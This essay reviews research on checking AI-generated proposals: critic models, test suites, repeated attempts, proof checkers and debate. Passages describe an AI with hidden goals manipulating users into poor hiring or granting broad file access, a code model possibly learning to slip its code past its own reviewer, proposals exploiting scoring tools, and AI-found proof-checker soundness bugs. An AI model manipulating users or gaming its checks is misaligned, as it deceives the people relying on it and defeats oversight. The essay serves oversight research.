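In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdicts on claims and let them open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants rated the documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they also had a fluent written explanation, they used the documents less often, though they still turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. The documents were one click away in the same window, whereas in an earlier study with links to outside websites, people followed a link only 22–28% of the time.

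For code, the most useful evidence is a location and a failure that the reader can reproduce. A finding about the file function could begin with the line that contains `startswith`, then show a call that opens "/safedir_private/keys" and its output. The verdict "insecure" and the tool's confidence can come afterwards, so that the selector sees the function open the wrong file before learning what the tool concluded.

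Without such a demonstration, even an expert may reject a correct finding. Trębacz, who helped build OpenAI's code reviewer, said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and realized it was right only after an hour's work. Experienced engineers hired to grade the reviewer's comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written. By contrast, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a scientist who could confirm an AI's claim of data leakage (test data getting into a model's training) by checking the reviewed paper's code.

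### Showing arguments for both answers

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer than people who didn't. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the planned tests found no overall benefit. Final scores were 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, while the model alone scored 75%. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

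This method is therefore most suitable where a missed error would do serious harm. In a similar experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024), weak AI models acted as judges. Arguments for both sides made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong but less accurate when it was right. According to the deference calculation, this trade-off becomes less favourable as the AI improves.

For the file function, the argument in favour is that `abspath` removes "..", so the function always compares full paths. The argument against is that "/safedir_private/keys" passes the comparison. Both are true, but only the second gives an input that breaks the requirement. A selector can compare arguments more easily if each side has to supply an example to run.

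### A second AI that gives private advice

The AI that made a proposal may also argue for it in conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI could protect people from manipulation. 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and which files a coding agent could access. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or open their whole home directory to the agent.

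For half the participants, a second AI followed the conversation as an adviser. After each message, it either stayed silent or sent the person a warning that the first AI never saw. It could not block anything. The adviser was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than Gemini 3 Flash, which did the persuading.

The persuader achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% of the time with it. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business strategy. The 19-point reduction for hiring was not statistically significant.

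The adviser also gave false alarms. When the first AI had no hidden goal, people with an adviser made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often. In hiring, for example, the adviser too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. In the file scenario, the figures overstate the harm, because cautious users typically offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading only the files the agent needed.

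Whether the adviser helps overall depends on how often the first AI is manipulative. If q is the share of such conversations and both mistakes cost the same, the adviser is worth having when

35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q)

which means when q is above about 20%. If giving in to manipulation costs ten times as much as needless caution, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. Half the conversations in the experiment involved a hidden goal, probably far more than in ordinary use, so the averages alone do not show that everyone should have an adviser.

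### Limiting the number of findings

A list of findings also directs the reader's attention, even if every item is correct. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, describe a small trial with a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. ChatGPT then wrote a detailed critique without a rating, and four other people used the critique to rate the paper, giving it 5, 5, 5 and 6.

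Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique, with its long list of strengths and weaknesses, drew everyone towards the middle of the scale. Two of the four never opened the paper, so they could weigh only the issues listed in the critique. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique, so the same list can support quite different conclusions.

The trial involved only one paper and four people, with no comparison group that rated the paper without the critique, so it can't establish the effect. But it illustrates a risk for teams. If four colleagues agree after reading the same AI report, they may not have reached their opinions independently, so some of them should judge the proposal before they see the report.

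The list of research questions in Recchia and colleagues' second study shows another drawback of length. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert. In the first wave, which had 67 participants, people with the list scored slightly but significantly lower than people without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added the bonus. The researchers suggest the list may have divided people's attention and led them to follow poor suggestions.

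A tool can show the few findings that matter most and keep the rest available on request. But a short list steers attention, because readers may assume that the omitted issues don't matter. If the tool ranks findings by the harm they could cause and explains each ranking, readers can at least disagree with the order.

### When the tool reports no findings

After a clean report, a selector may be tempted to skip reading the proposal. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk of OpenAI's reviewer and warn against treating a clean review "as a guarantee of safety". In her talk, Trębacz said that some people had already begun to rely on the reviewer's approval in this way, but that the problem did not yet seem prominent, judging by how many issues later got through.

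Relying too heavily on a good tool can cancel its benefit. In the earlier example, a tool and a selector each catch 53 of 100 bad proposals, independently of each other. If the selector reads the 47 that the tool passes as carefully as ever, about 22 get through. If the tool's clean report makes the selector half as likely to notice a flaw, about 35 get through. If the selector stops reading, all 47 get through, as many as without the tool. With a weaker tool that catches only 40, a selector who stops reading lets 60 through, 13 more than without the tool.

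A team can measure how a clean report affects reviewers by planting flaws that the tool is known to miss. The team shows the clean report to a random half of the reviewers and no report to the others, then compares how many in each half find the flaw. Recchia et al. and Jain et al. measured something similar, but their participants judged answers to questions and factual claims, not proposals that a tool had already cleared.

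A report can also look thorough and still miss the main flaw. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes five AI reviews of a function with a planted bug in how it estimated values between known interest rates. All five missed the bug, raised a plausible concern about whether the input was sorted, and then declared the code correct. In another of the paper's experiments, the AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, every time. Its success on familiar bugs did not predict how it would do on one that required specialist knowledge.

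The tool should therefore state what it did not check. For the repaired file function, which compares paths with "/safedir/", a clean report might read:

```
Findings: none
Paths tried:  /etc/passwd
              /safedir/../etc/passwd
              /safedir_private/keys
Not checked:  links inside /safedir
              changes between the check and the opening of the file
```

A selector who has never thought about links can now ask whether anyone is able to create one in that directory. The experiments above did not test this kind of statement, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The statement is also limited to gaps that the tool or its designers identified. A reviewer that focused on sorting and overlooked how the function estimated interest rates would probably not have listed that method as unchecked.

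## Combining tools and screening many proposals

A selector who worries that one tool might miss flaws can run more than one, but then has to decide which to run first and what to do when they disagree.

### Choosing the order

Suppose the selector discards a proposal as soon as any tool rejects it. The order then makes no difference to which proposals survive, but it changes the cost, because a discarded proposal needs no further checks. If tool A costs c_A per proposal and rejects a share r_A of them, and tool B costs c_B and rejects r_B, the average cost per proposal is

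A first: c_A + (1 − r_A) · c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − r_B) · c_A

Running tool A first is cheaper when its cost per rejection, c_A / r_A, is lower than tool B's, c_B / r_B. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Haiku at high effort cost 0.8¢ per review and Opus at medium effort cost 9.5¢. If one patch in six is bad, Haiku rejects about 18% of all patches, at 4.4¢ per rejection, and Opus rejects about 14%, at 70¢. The average cost per patch is then 8.6¢ with Haiku first and 10.1¢ with Opus first. With three or more tools, the selector should recalculate each rejection rate on the proposals that remain, because a tool that repeats an earlier check will reject few of them.

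The rule counts false alarms the same as correct rejections, and in this example more than half of the patches Haiku rejects are good. A selector can therefore use the rule to order tools it has already chosen, but not to decide which tools are worth using.

Some tools also depend on others. If a test takes its inputs from a critic's list of suspicious paths, the critic has to run first. It also makes sense to have a critic look for destructive commands before a dry run. The selector's own reading usually takes the most effort, so it belongs near the end. If someone repairs the proposal, the earlier verdicts apply only to the old version, so the tools have to run again.

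Requiring every tool to accept a proposal is reasonable when each checks a different attribute the proposal must have. If the file function has to refuse outside files and answer within a second, a critic's approval can't make up for a failed speed test. When two tools check the same attribute, requiring both to accept reduces false acceptances but adds false alarms, which is worthwhile when a missed flaw would do serious harm. A selector who would lose more by discarding good proposals can reject only what both tools reject, or read the proposals on which they disagree.

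### Two critics that miss the same flaws

Take the critic from the earlier examples, with a false acceptance rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 6%, and add a second critic with the same rates. If either can reject a proposal, a bad one gets through only when both critics miss it. With *a* as the false acceptance rate and ρ as the correlation between their errors,

share of bad proposals that both miss = a² + ρ · a(1 − a)

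If the errors are independent, this is .47², or 22%. If they correlate at .6, it is .221 + .6 × .249, or 37%. The table uses the same correlation for false alarms.

| Correlation | Bad proposals that get through | Good proposals lost | Good share among accepted, if one in six is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 12% | 95% |
| .6 | 37% | 8% | 93% |
| 1 (same as one critic) | 47% | 6% | 91% |

The loss of good proposals is highest, at exactly 12%, if the two critics never raise a false alarm about the same one.

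Shen and colleagues compared Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort on the same 55 wrong patches. Both models rejected 22, Opus alone rejected 7, and Haiku alone rejected 5. Both accepted the other 21 (38%), compared with about 13 if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their verdicts was .57. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, while the choice of model and effort explained only 5%.

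Even so, the second critic was good value. Haiku caught 5 of the 26 wrong patches that Opus had missed, for less than a cent per patch. Raising Opus's effort to high caught only one more wrong patch than Opus had caught before, and cost about 2.6¢ per patch. However, the pair would have rejected between four and six of the 35 correct patches, compared with two for Opus alone. Both models also come from one company, and some of the 21 patches that both accepted may have been correct, given the doubts about that study's labels.

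Taking a majority vote among several critics can let through more bad proposals than using a single critic. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example. Suppose 60% of bad proposals are deceptive and have a 75% chance of fooling any given critic, while the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single critic accepts 47% of the bad proposals, a majority of three accepts 51%, and a very large panel accepts 60%, because most of its critics will be fooled by each deceptive proposal. Requiring all three critics to accept a proposal would let through only 25% of the bad ones.

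Real answers can show the same pattern. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers had fooled at least six of the judges. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so a slightly larger share of the accepted answers were wrong. But on graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Whether voting helps therefore depends on how many of the wrong answers fool most judges.

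### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

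This matters for a critic that works out its own answer and compares it with the proposal, because the critic will approve any mistake it also made. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself because they shared some of its mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so that much agreement doesn't show that they think alike. The researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers.

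After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the researchers found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose.

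Both papers measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions, where models may agree just because one wrong option is tempting to anyone. The models they tested are now old. More capable models shared more errors, which suggests that current models might share even more, but the direct evidence on current critics comes mostly from the single pair in Shen and colleagues' study. A selector can reasonably prefer a second critic from another company, but shouldn't assume that its errors are independent of the first critic's.

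### When the same model writes and reviews

In OpenAI's Codex, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so a misunderstanding that caused a flaw may also lead the reviewer to approve it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has stopped being better at finding errors than at avoiding them, or has learned to get its code past its own review. They have no clean way to measure either directly, so they compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex's code and in people's code. Code authors acted on 46% of its comments on Codex's code and 53% of those on people's code. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is still similarly effective on both, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of code changes may differ.

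This comparison could easily miss a shared blind spot. Suppose the human changes and the Codex changes each contain 100 flaws, and the reviewer comments on 60 of the flaws in the human changes but only 30 of those in the Codex changes. If authors act on half the comments in each group, the two rates are identical. The reviewer would comment less on Codex's code, but it would also do so if Codex wrote better code.

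The researchers' test on issues that an earlier reviewer had found is more relevant because it measures the share of flaws that the reviewer finds, which was consistently lower for Codex's code. A stronger test would compare the share the reviewer finds in each kind of code using flaws discovered in other ways, such as through failures after release or a review by another company's model.

The reviewer can also run code, which makes it less dependent on the model's predictions. If it calls the file function on "/safedir_private/keys", the file opens whether or not the model predicted it would. But the model still chooses which paths to try.

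OpenAI trains this reviewer separately from the automatic checks used to train the code-writing model. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy a check may learn habits that make later review worse. A tool that helped train a generator may therefore have a higher false acceptance rate on that generator's proposals than on work from other sources.

### A second critic or a different kind of tool

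When a second critic's errors correlate at .6 with the first's, the two together miss 37% of bad proposals. The first critic misses 47% alone, so adding a tool with independent errors would give the same result even if that tool missed 79% (.47 × .79 ≈ .37). A test suite that catches only a quarter of bad proposals can therefore be a better addition than a critic that catches half, provided the suite's errors are independent and it raises no more false alarms.

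Tests and critics often miss different things. Two critics might both approve the file function because its code and comment read well, but a test that generates neighbouring directories is unaffected by how the code reads. Shen and colleagues cite the R2E-Gym project, which found that checkers that run code and checkers that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together.

Two different kinds of tools can still miss the same flaw, because an AI's misreading of the task can affect its code, tests and specification alike. Evaluators can check for this by running both tools on proposals with known flaws and counting how many both accept.

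A second critic is still the better choice for some attributes that are hard to test, such as whether a plan is clear or whether code will be hard to maintain. In those cases the selector can at least give the two critics different questions, for example asking one to find missing requirements and the other to find inputs that break the program.

### Trying again until a tool accepts

Generating another proposal is often easy, so a selector may let the AI keep trying until a tool accepts one. If one attempt in ten is good and the tool has the same error rates as before, the earlier formula implies that only about 18% of accepted proposals are good.

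Iyengar gives the probability of ending up with a good proposal within N attempts. If *g* is the chance that an attempt is good and accepted (here .094), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (here .517),

probability of a good result = (g / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The part in brackets approaches 1 as N grows, so the result approaches g / s and can't exceed it.

| Maximum attempts | Ends with a good proposal | Ends with a bad proposal | Nothing accepted | Chance that N attempts would include a good one |
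|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% | 19% |
| 5 | 18% | 80% | 3% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | Under 1% | 65% |

With more attempts, the AI is likely to produce a good proposal, but the tool can't pick it out. A better tool raises the limit. Adding the second critic raises it from 18% to 22% if the two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.6, or to 31% if the errors are independent. A single tool with a false acceptance rate of 5% and the same false alarm rate would raise it to 68%. With a sound proof checker and the right specification, the limit is close to 100%, so the only downside of extra attempts is the time and money they take.

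Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this limit on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated many solutions with each model, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on the accepted solutions. For several weaker models, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

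The researchers also counted the harm from bad solutions. When the harm from a bad solution was four times the benefit of a good one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts.

Extra attempts can do harm because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI tries each of 100 tasks until the tool accepts an attempt. It succeeds on 80% of attempts at the 50 easy tasks and on 2% of attempts at the 50 hard ones.

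| Attempt | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38.5 | 27.7 | 58% |
| Second | 6.3 | 12.7 | 33% |
| Third | 1.1 | 6.4 | 15% |

The easy tasks mostly finish on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where nearly everything the tool accepts is bad. If a bad proposal does as much harm as a good one does good, the first attempt is beneficial on balance but the second is harmful. A selector should therefore check how many attempts the tool rejected before it accepted a proposal, because acceptance on the third attempt is much weaker evidence than acceptance on the first.

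### Error rates change with the generator and the number of attempts

Iyengar reanalyzed public data and found that a tool's false acceptance rate depends on which model wrote the proposals. On one of the benchmarks that Stroebl and colleagues used, the original tests missed a larger share of stronger models' mistakes. They accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

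Weaker models' accepted solutions are still worse, because weaker models make many more mistakes. Suppose Vicuna is right on 5% of 1,000 attempts and GPT-4o on 90%, and the tests accept every correct solution. The tests then accept 50 good and about 14 bad solutions from Vicuna, so 22% of its accepted solutions are bad. They accept 900 good and 31 bad ones from GPT-4o, so 3% are bad. But someone who had measured how often the tests accept Vicuna's wrong solutions would expect them to accept only one or two of GPT-4o's, not 31. Teams therefore need to measure their tools again when they change the generator.

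How strict a tool should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar examined an AI agent's fixes for real software issues and another model's estimate of the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting only fixes with an estimate of at least 50% lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there were no others to submit instead. The best policy was to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This analysis treats submitting nothing as no better than submitting a bad fix, so the filter should be stricter when a bad fix would harm the selector.

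### Choosing the highest score

Many tools give a score instead of a verdict, and the selector can generate many proposals and take the highest-scoring one. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gao and colleagues of how optimising for an imperfect reward model can make true performance worse.

The earlier model of ten proposals shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool's score has a correlation of .5 with a proposal's true worth. On average, the best of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and that proposal's true worth is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 proposals, the figures are 2.51 and 1.25. Screening more proposals therefore improves the chosen proposal on average, but also widens the gap between its score and its true worth.

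Now suppose that one proposal in 100 exploits a weakness in the tool. It gets the highest possible score, but its true worth is −3. Screening more proposals makes it more likely that the pool includes one of these and that it wins.

| Number of proposals | Chance that an exploit is among them | Average true worth of the highest scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.44 |
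| 1,000 | Almost 100% | −3.00 |

Here a selector does better with ten proposals than with 100, although the winning score is higher with 100.

Real scores don't always fail in this way. Iyengar shows that, as the number of proposals grows, the chance of choosing a good one approaches the share of good proposals among those with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all the proposals the tool accepts. On the competition mathematics problems, taking the answer with the highest combined score from many weak judges was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the AI judges accepted. On the science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict. Before relying on the highest score, a selector should check a sample of top-scoring proposals,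 because a tool can be accurate on average but unreliable for the proposals it scores highest.

### Noticing when screening stops working

A rising pass rate can mean that proposals are improving or that more bad proposals are getting through. The example tool accepts 52% of proposals when one in ten is good. If its acceptance rate rises to 80% only because proposals have improved, about 70% of all proposals must now be good, and more than 80% of accepted ones should be. If follow-up shows that only 18% of accepted proposals are good, as before, the tool's false acceptance rate must have risen from 47% to about 77%.

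Outcomes can take months to appear, so a team can also use *withheld checks*, which are tests or reviews that the generator never sees and that nobody uses to choose proposals. If the pass rate on the visible tests rises from 50% to 80% while the rate on the withheld tests stays near 50%, the proposals are probably fitting the visible tests. Stroebl and colleagues found their gap this way, and they point out that they would have missed it if they had used the original tests both to select the solutions and to grade them.

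A withheld check stops being independent once people act on its results too often. If a team rejects every proposal that fails the check and asks for another, the check becomes one more test that proposals can pass by chance, and the team needs new checks. Withheld checks can also have the same gaps as visible ones, especially if the same person or model wrote both. Someone should therefore also carefully review a random sample of accepted proposals.

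The cheapest remedy is to make fewer attempts and set the maximum in advance. When a task reaches the maximum, the selector can clarify the instructions, use a stronger generator, or ask a person to do the work. Switching to another model of similar strength may help less than expected. Iyengar calculates that, on one set of mathematics problems, splitting the attempts between two models would have raised the chance of at least one correct answer by five percentage points if the models had failed independently. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because both models tended to fail on the same problems.

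## Whether the tools only move the problem to themselves

Every tool leaves something for a person to judge, such as whether a finding matters or whether a specification is complete. This invites the objection that the tools achieve nothing. The objection has three premises:

1. A selector's choice can depend only on what the selector perceives.
2. A tool's result has hidden attributes of its own: whether the critic is right, the test suite adequate, the simulator accurate or the specification complete.
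3. To judge those attributes, the selector must either perceive them unaided or use another tool, whose result has hidden attributes too.

The objection is that each tool replaces one hidden attribute with another, so the selector gains nothing. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, makes this case against proof checkers under the heading "Who Checks the Checker?" Recchia and colleagues describe a similar "dependency trap," in which people want an AI's help where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but need that judgment to know whether the AI is still reliable.

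The first premise is nearly right, though a selector may also accept work unread because of its source's record. The second is true of every tool. The third is also true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the new hidden attribute may be much easier to judge than the old one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Galle had to trust the telescope, but anyone could test one by pointing it at a distant church tower and then walking over to look.

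The objection also assumes that a result is worthless unless the selector can be sure of it. In the example of 600 proposals, the AI reviewer missed 47% of the bad ones, but relying on it still raised the share of good proposals from 83% to 91%. A selector can benefit from knowing a tool's error rates without knowing whether any particular result is right.

Whether a tool helps therefore depends partly on its *remaining check*, which is what a person must still judge before trusting the result.

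### Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it

Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 attempts, ending with 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The difference in work grows quickly for larger numbers, and the person checking doesn't have to trust the person or program that proposed the factors.

A failing input works the same way. A selector who runs the file function on "/safedir_private/keys" sees the file open, whether the path came from an expert, a critic with a poor record or a random generator. The selector then only has to judge whether the function should have refused that path, which depends on what the selector wants. But some findings can't be confirmed by running anything, such as a critic's report that a plan will demoralise the staff.

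This reply doesn't help when a tool reports nothing. Although a single multiplication can show that 8,051 isn't prime, it can't show that a number is.

### A small checker that many people share

To rely on a proof that a whole class of flaws is absent, the selector has to understand the theorem's statement and trust the checker, but doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, has about 5,000 lines of code, while the software that helps people write proofs has millions. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 2,600 times as long as the kernel that checks it. Lean's users can share the work of examining the kernel because it checks all their proofs.

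Even a short program can have faults. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a *soundness bug* as one that lets a checker accept a false statement. *The Industrialization of Noise* cites a series of such bugs in 2026 and a widely publicised AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel wrongly accepted. (The conjecture is that anyone who starts from a positive whole number, halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd will eventually reach 1.)

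*postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a forum page, quotes an account of how the kernel dropped unused parameters before checking them when it simplified a certain kind of definition. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean (2026) reports that the kernel bug could get past Comparator as well. A false proof can therefore pass both the kernel and a separate checker if it exploits a bug in each.

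*The Industrialization of Noise* concludes that there are now so many proofs that most flaws will go undetected, and that one defect can affect everything built on it. Defects can spread this way. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. But it doesn't follow from the kernel bug that most flaws will go undetected. A program could trigger that bug only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the mistake, so someone writing an honest proof was unlikely to trigger it. Once the developers had fixed the kernel, anyone could also recheck old proofs with the new version.

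An AI that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find such a bug than an honest author is. This is a reason to use several checkers and keep them up to date. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* compares checkers on shared tests, including proofs that they should reject. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro exposed a soundness bug while working to verify a Lean checker in Lean itself. But Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that this checker derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

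Some remaining checks need no judgment, such as looking for placeholders in a proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written, Lean-compiled proofs because they contained placeholders.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

A proof checker runs on other software and on a processor, and these can be faulty too. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) cites a 1994 Pentium processor that made mistakes in division. The checker also depends on a *compiler*, the program that translates human-readable source code into machine instructions.

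*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source code contained none. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first made the login program accept a secret password whenever the compiler translated it. The second put both additions into the new compiler whenever the compiler translated its own source code. Thompson could then delete the additions from the source code, and each compiler would still pass them to the next. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who use untrusted code.

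Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a test that uses a second, trusted compiler. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The trusted compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, which produces an intermediate compiler.
2. The intermediate compiler translates the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

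The intermediate compiler may contain different machine instructions from the suspect one, but if both follow the source code, they should behave identically and so should turn the same source code into the same result. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code. Someone still has to read the source code for flaws, but the match makes that reading useful again. Thompson's argument rules out certainty for anyone who didn't build everything themselves, but Wheeler's method makes deception harder, because an attacker now has to corrupt the second compiler as well.

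### One validation for many proposals

Critics, tests and simulators have no equivalent of a small kernel, but people can share the work of validating them too. Suppose it takes 40 hours to measure a tool's error rates. Judging a proposal takes two hours without the tool and 20 minutes with it. If *V* is the time for validation, *u* the time per proposal without the tool and *t* the time with it, the tool saves time once the number of proposals exceeds

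V / (u − t)

Here that is 24 proposals. Whether it also improves the choices depends on the error rates.

Validating a tool requires proposals whose true state someone knows. The selector can get these by paying an expert to examine a few at length, or by waiting until past choices have succeeded or failed. An attribute that nobody could perceive at the time of choice may be obvious a year later. People can therefore judge a tool without an endless series of further tools.

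But the results may not carry over. A new generator can make different mistakes, and proposals with known answers are ones that people could eventually judge. Even a perfect record on such proposals is weak evidence of a tool's error rate on proposals whose flaws no expert could recognise.

The table shows what each tool leaves to a person.

| Tool | Remaining check when it reports a problem | Remaining check when it reports none |
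|---|---|---|
| Critique model | Does the flaw occur, and does it matter? | How often does the critic miss flaws in proposals like this one? |
| Automated tests | Is the expected result right, and did the test run properly? | Do the inputs and expected results cover what matters? |
| Simulation | Would the problem also occur outside the simulation? | Do the starting state, rules and assumed behaviour match reality closely enough? |
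| Machine-checked proof | Is the program wrong, or did the AI just fail to find a proof? | Does the theorem state what the selector wants, are its assumptions true, and is the checker sound? |

The checks in the last column are usually harder, but most of them concern the tool or its assumptions more than the individual proposal. A team can do much of that work once and reuse it, as long as later proposals resemble the earlier ones.

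### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Sometimes an AI can tell that an argument is wrong but can't point to the mistake, which leaves the selector with no finding to confirm. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. In the paper's experiments, people played the debaters. Each debater supports an answer with smaller claims, and the debate moves to one of those claims, then to part of that claim, until the judge can decide. This was meant to let an honest debater lead the judge to the flaw, so that the judge could assess a huge argument by examining a small part.

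A simple example involves RSA-2048, a number too large to factor by known methods. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by claiming that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because finding the false claim would mean factoring the number.

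Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the test would be much easier to find than a factor. But they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. To defend an answer, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this. After ten claims, someone defending a wrong answer has about five false ones to build on and doesn't need to know which they are.

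Random checks are likely to expose a flawed argument only if it has many flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and one false step would ruin it. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If it would take at least 100 false steps to make the conclusion wrong, 20 checks would expose a wrong conclusion about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support arguments only if they are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions can't be justified either way. An expert's long experience may justify their confidence even if they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check.

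*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into parts. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each part but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that part until it reaches a question for a human to judge. The prover scores points for correctly saying whether a probability is too high or too low, and scores more when the error is larger.

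Suppose a claim has ten parts, and both AIs know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still say that the whole claim is false. Whichever part the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is at most about one point. The prover therefore gains little by hiding the flaw.

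The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts do not greatly change the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

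where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. It would take errors in a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ can be 1,000.

To limit false acceptances, the method rejects even true arguments if the prover can't put them in a stable form. Long mathematical proofs are likely to be unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for less exact ones. The theory also works best when each claim has few parts, because its limit on the estimator's extra computation includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

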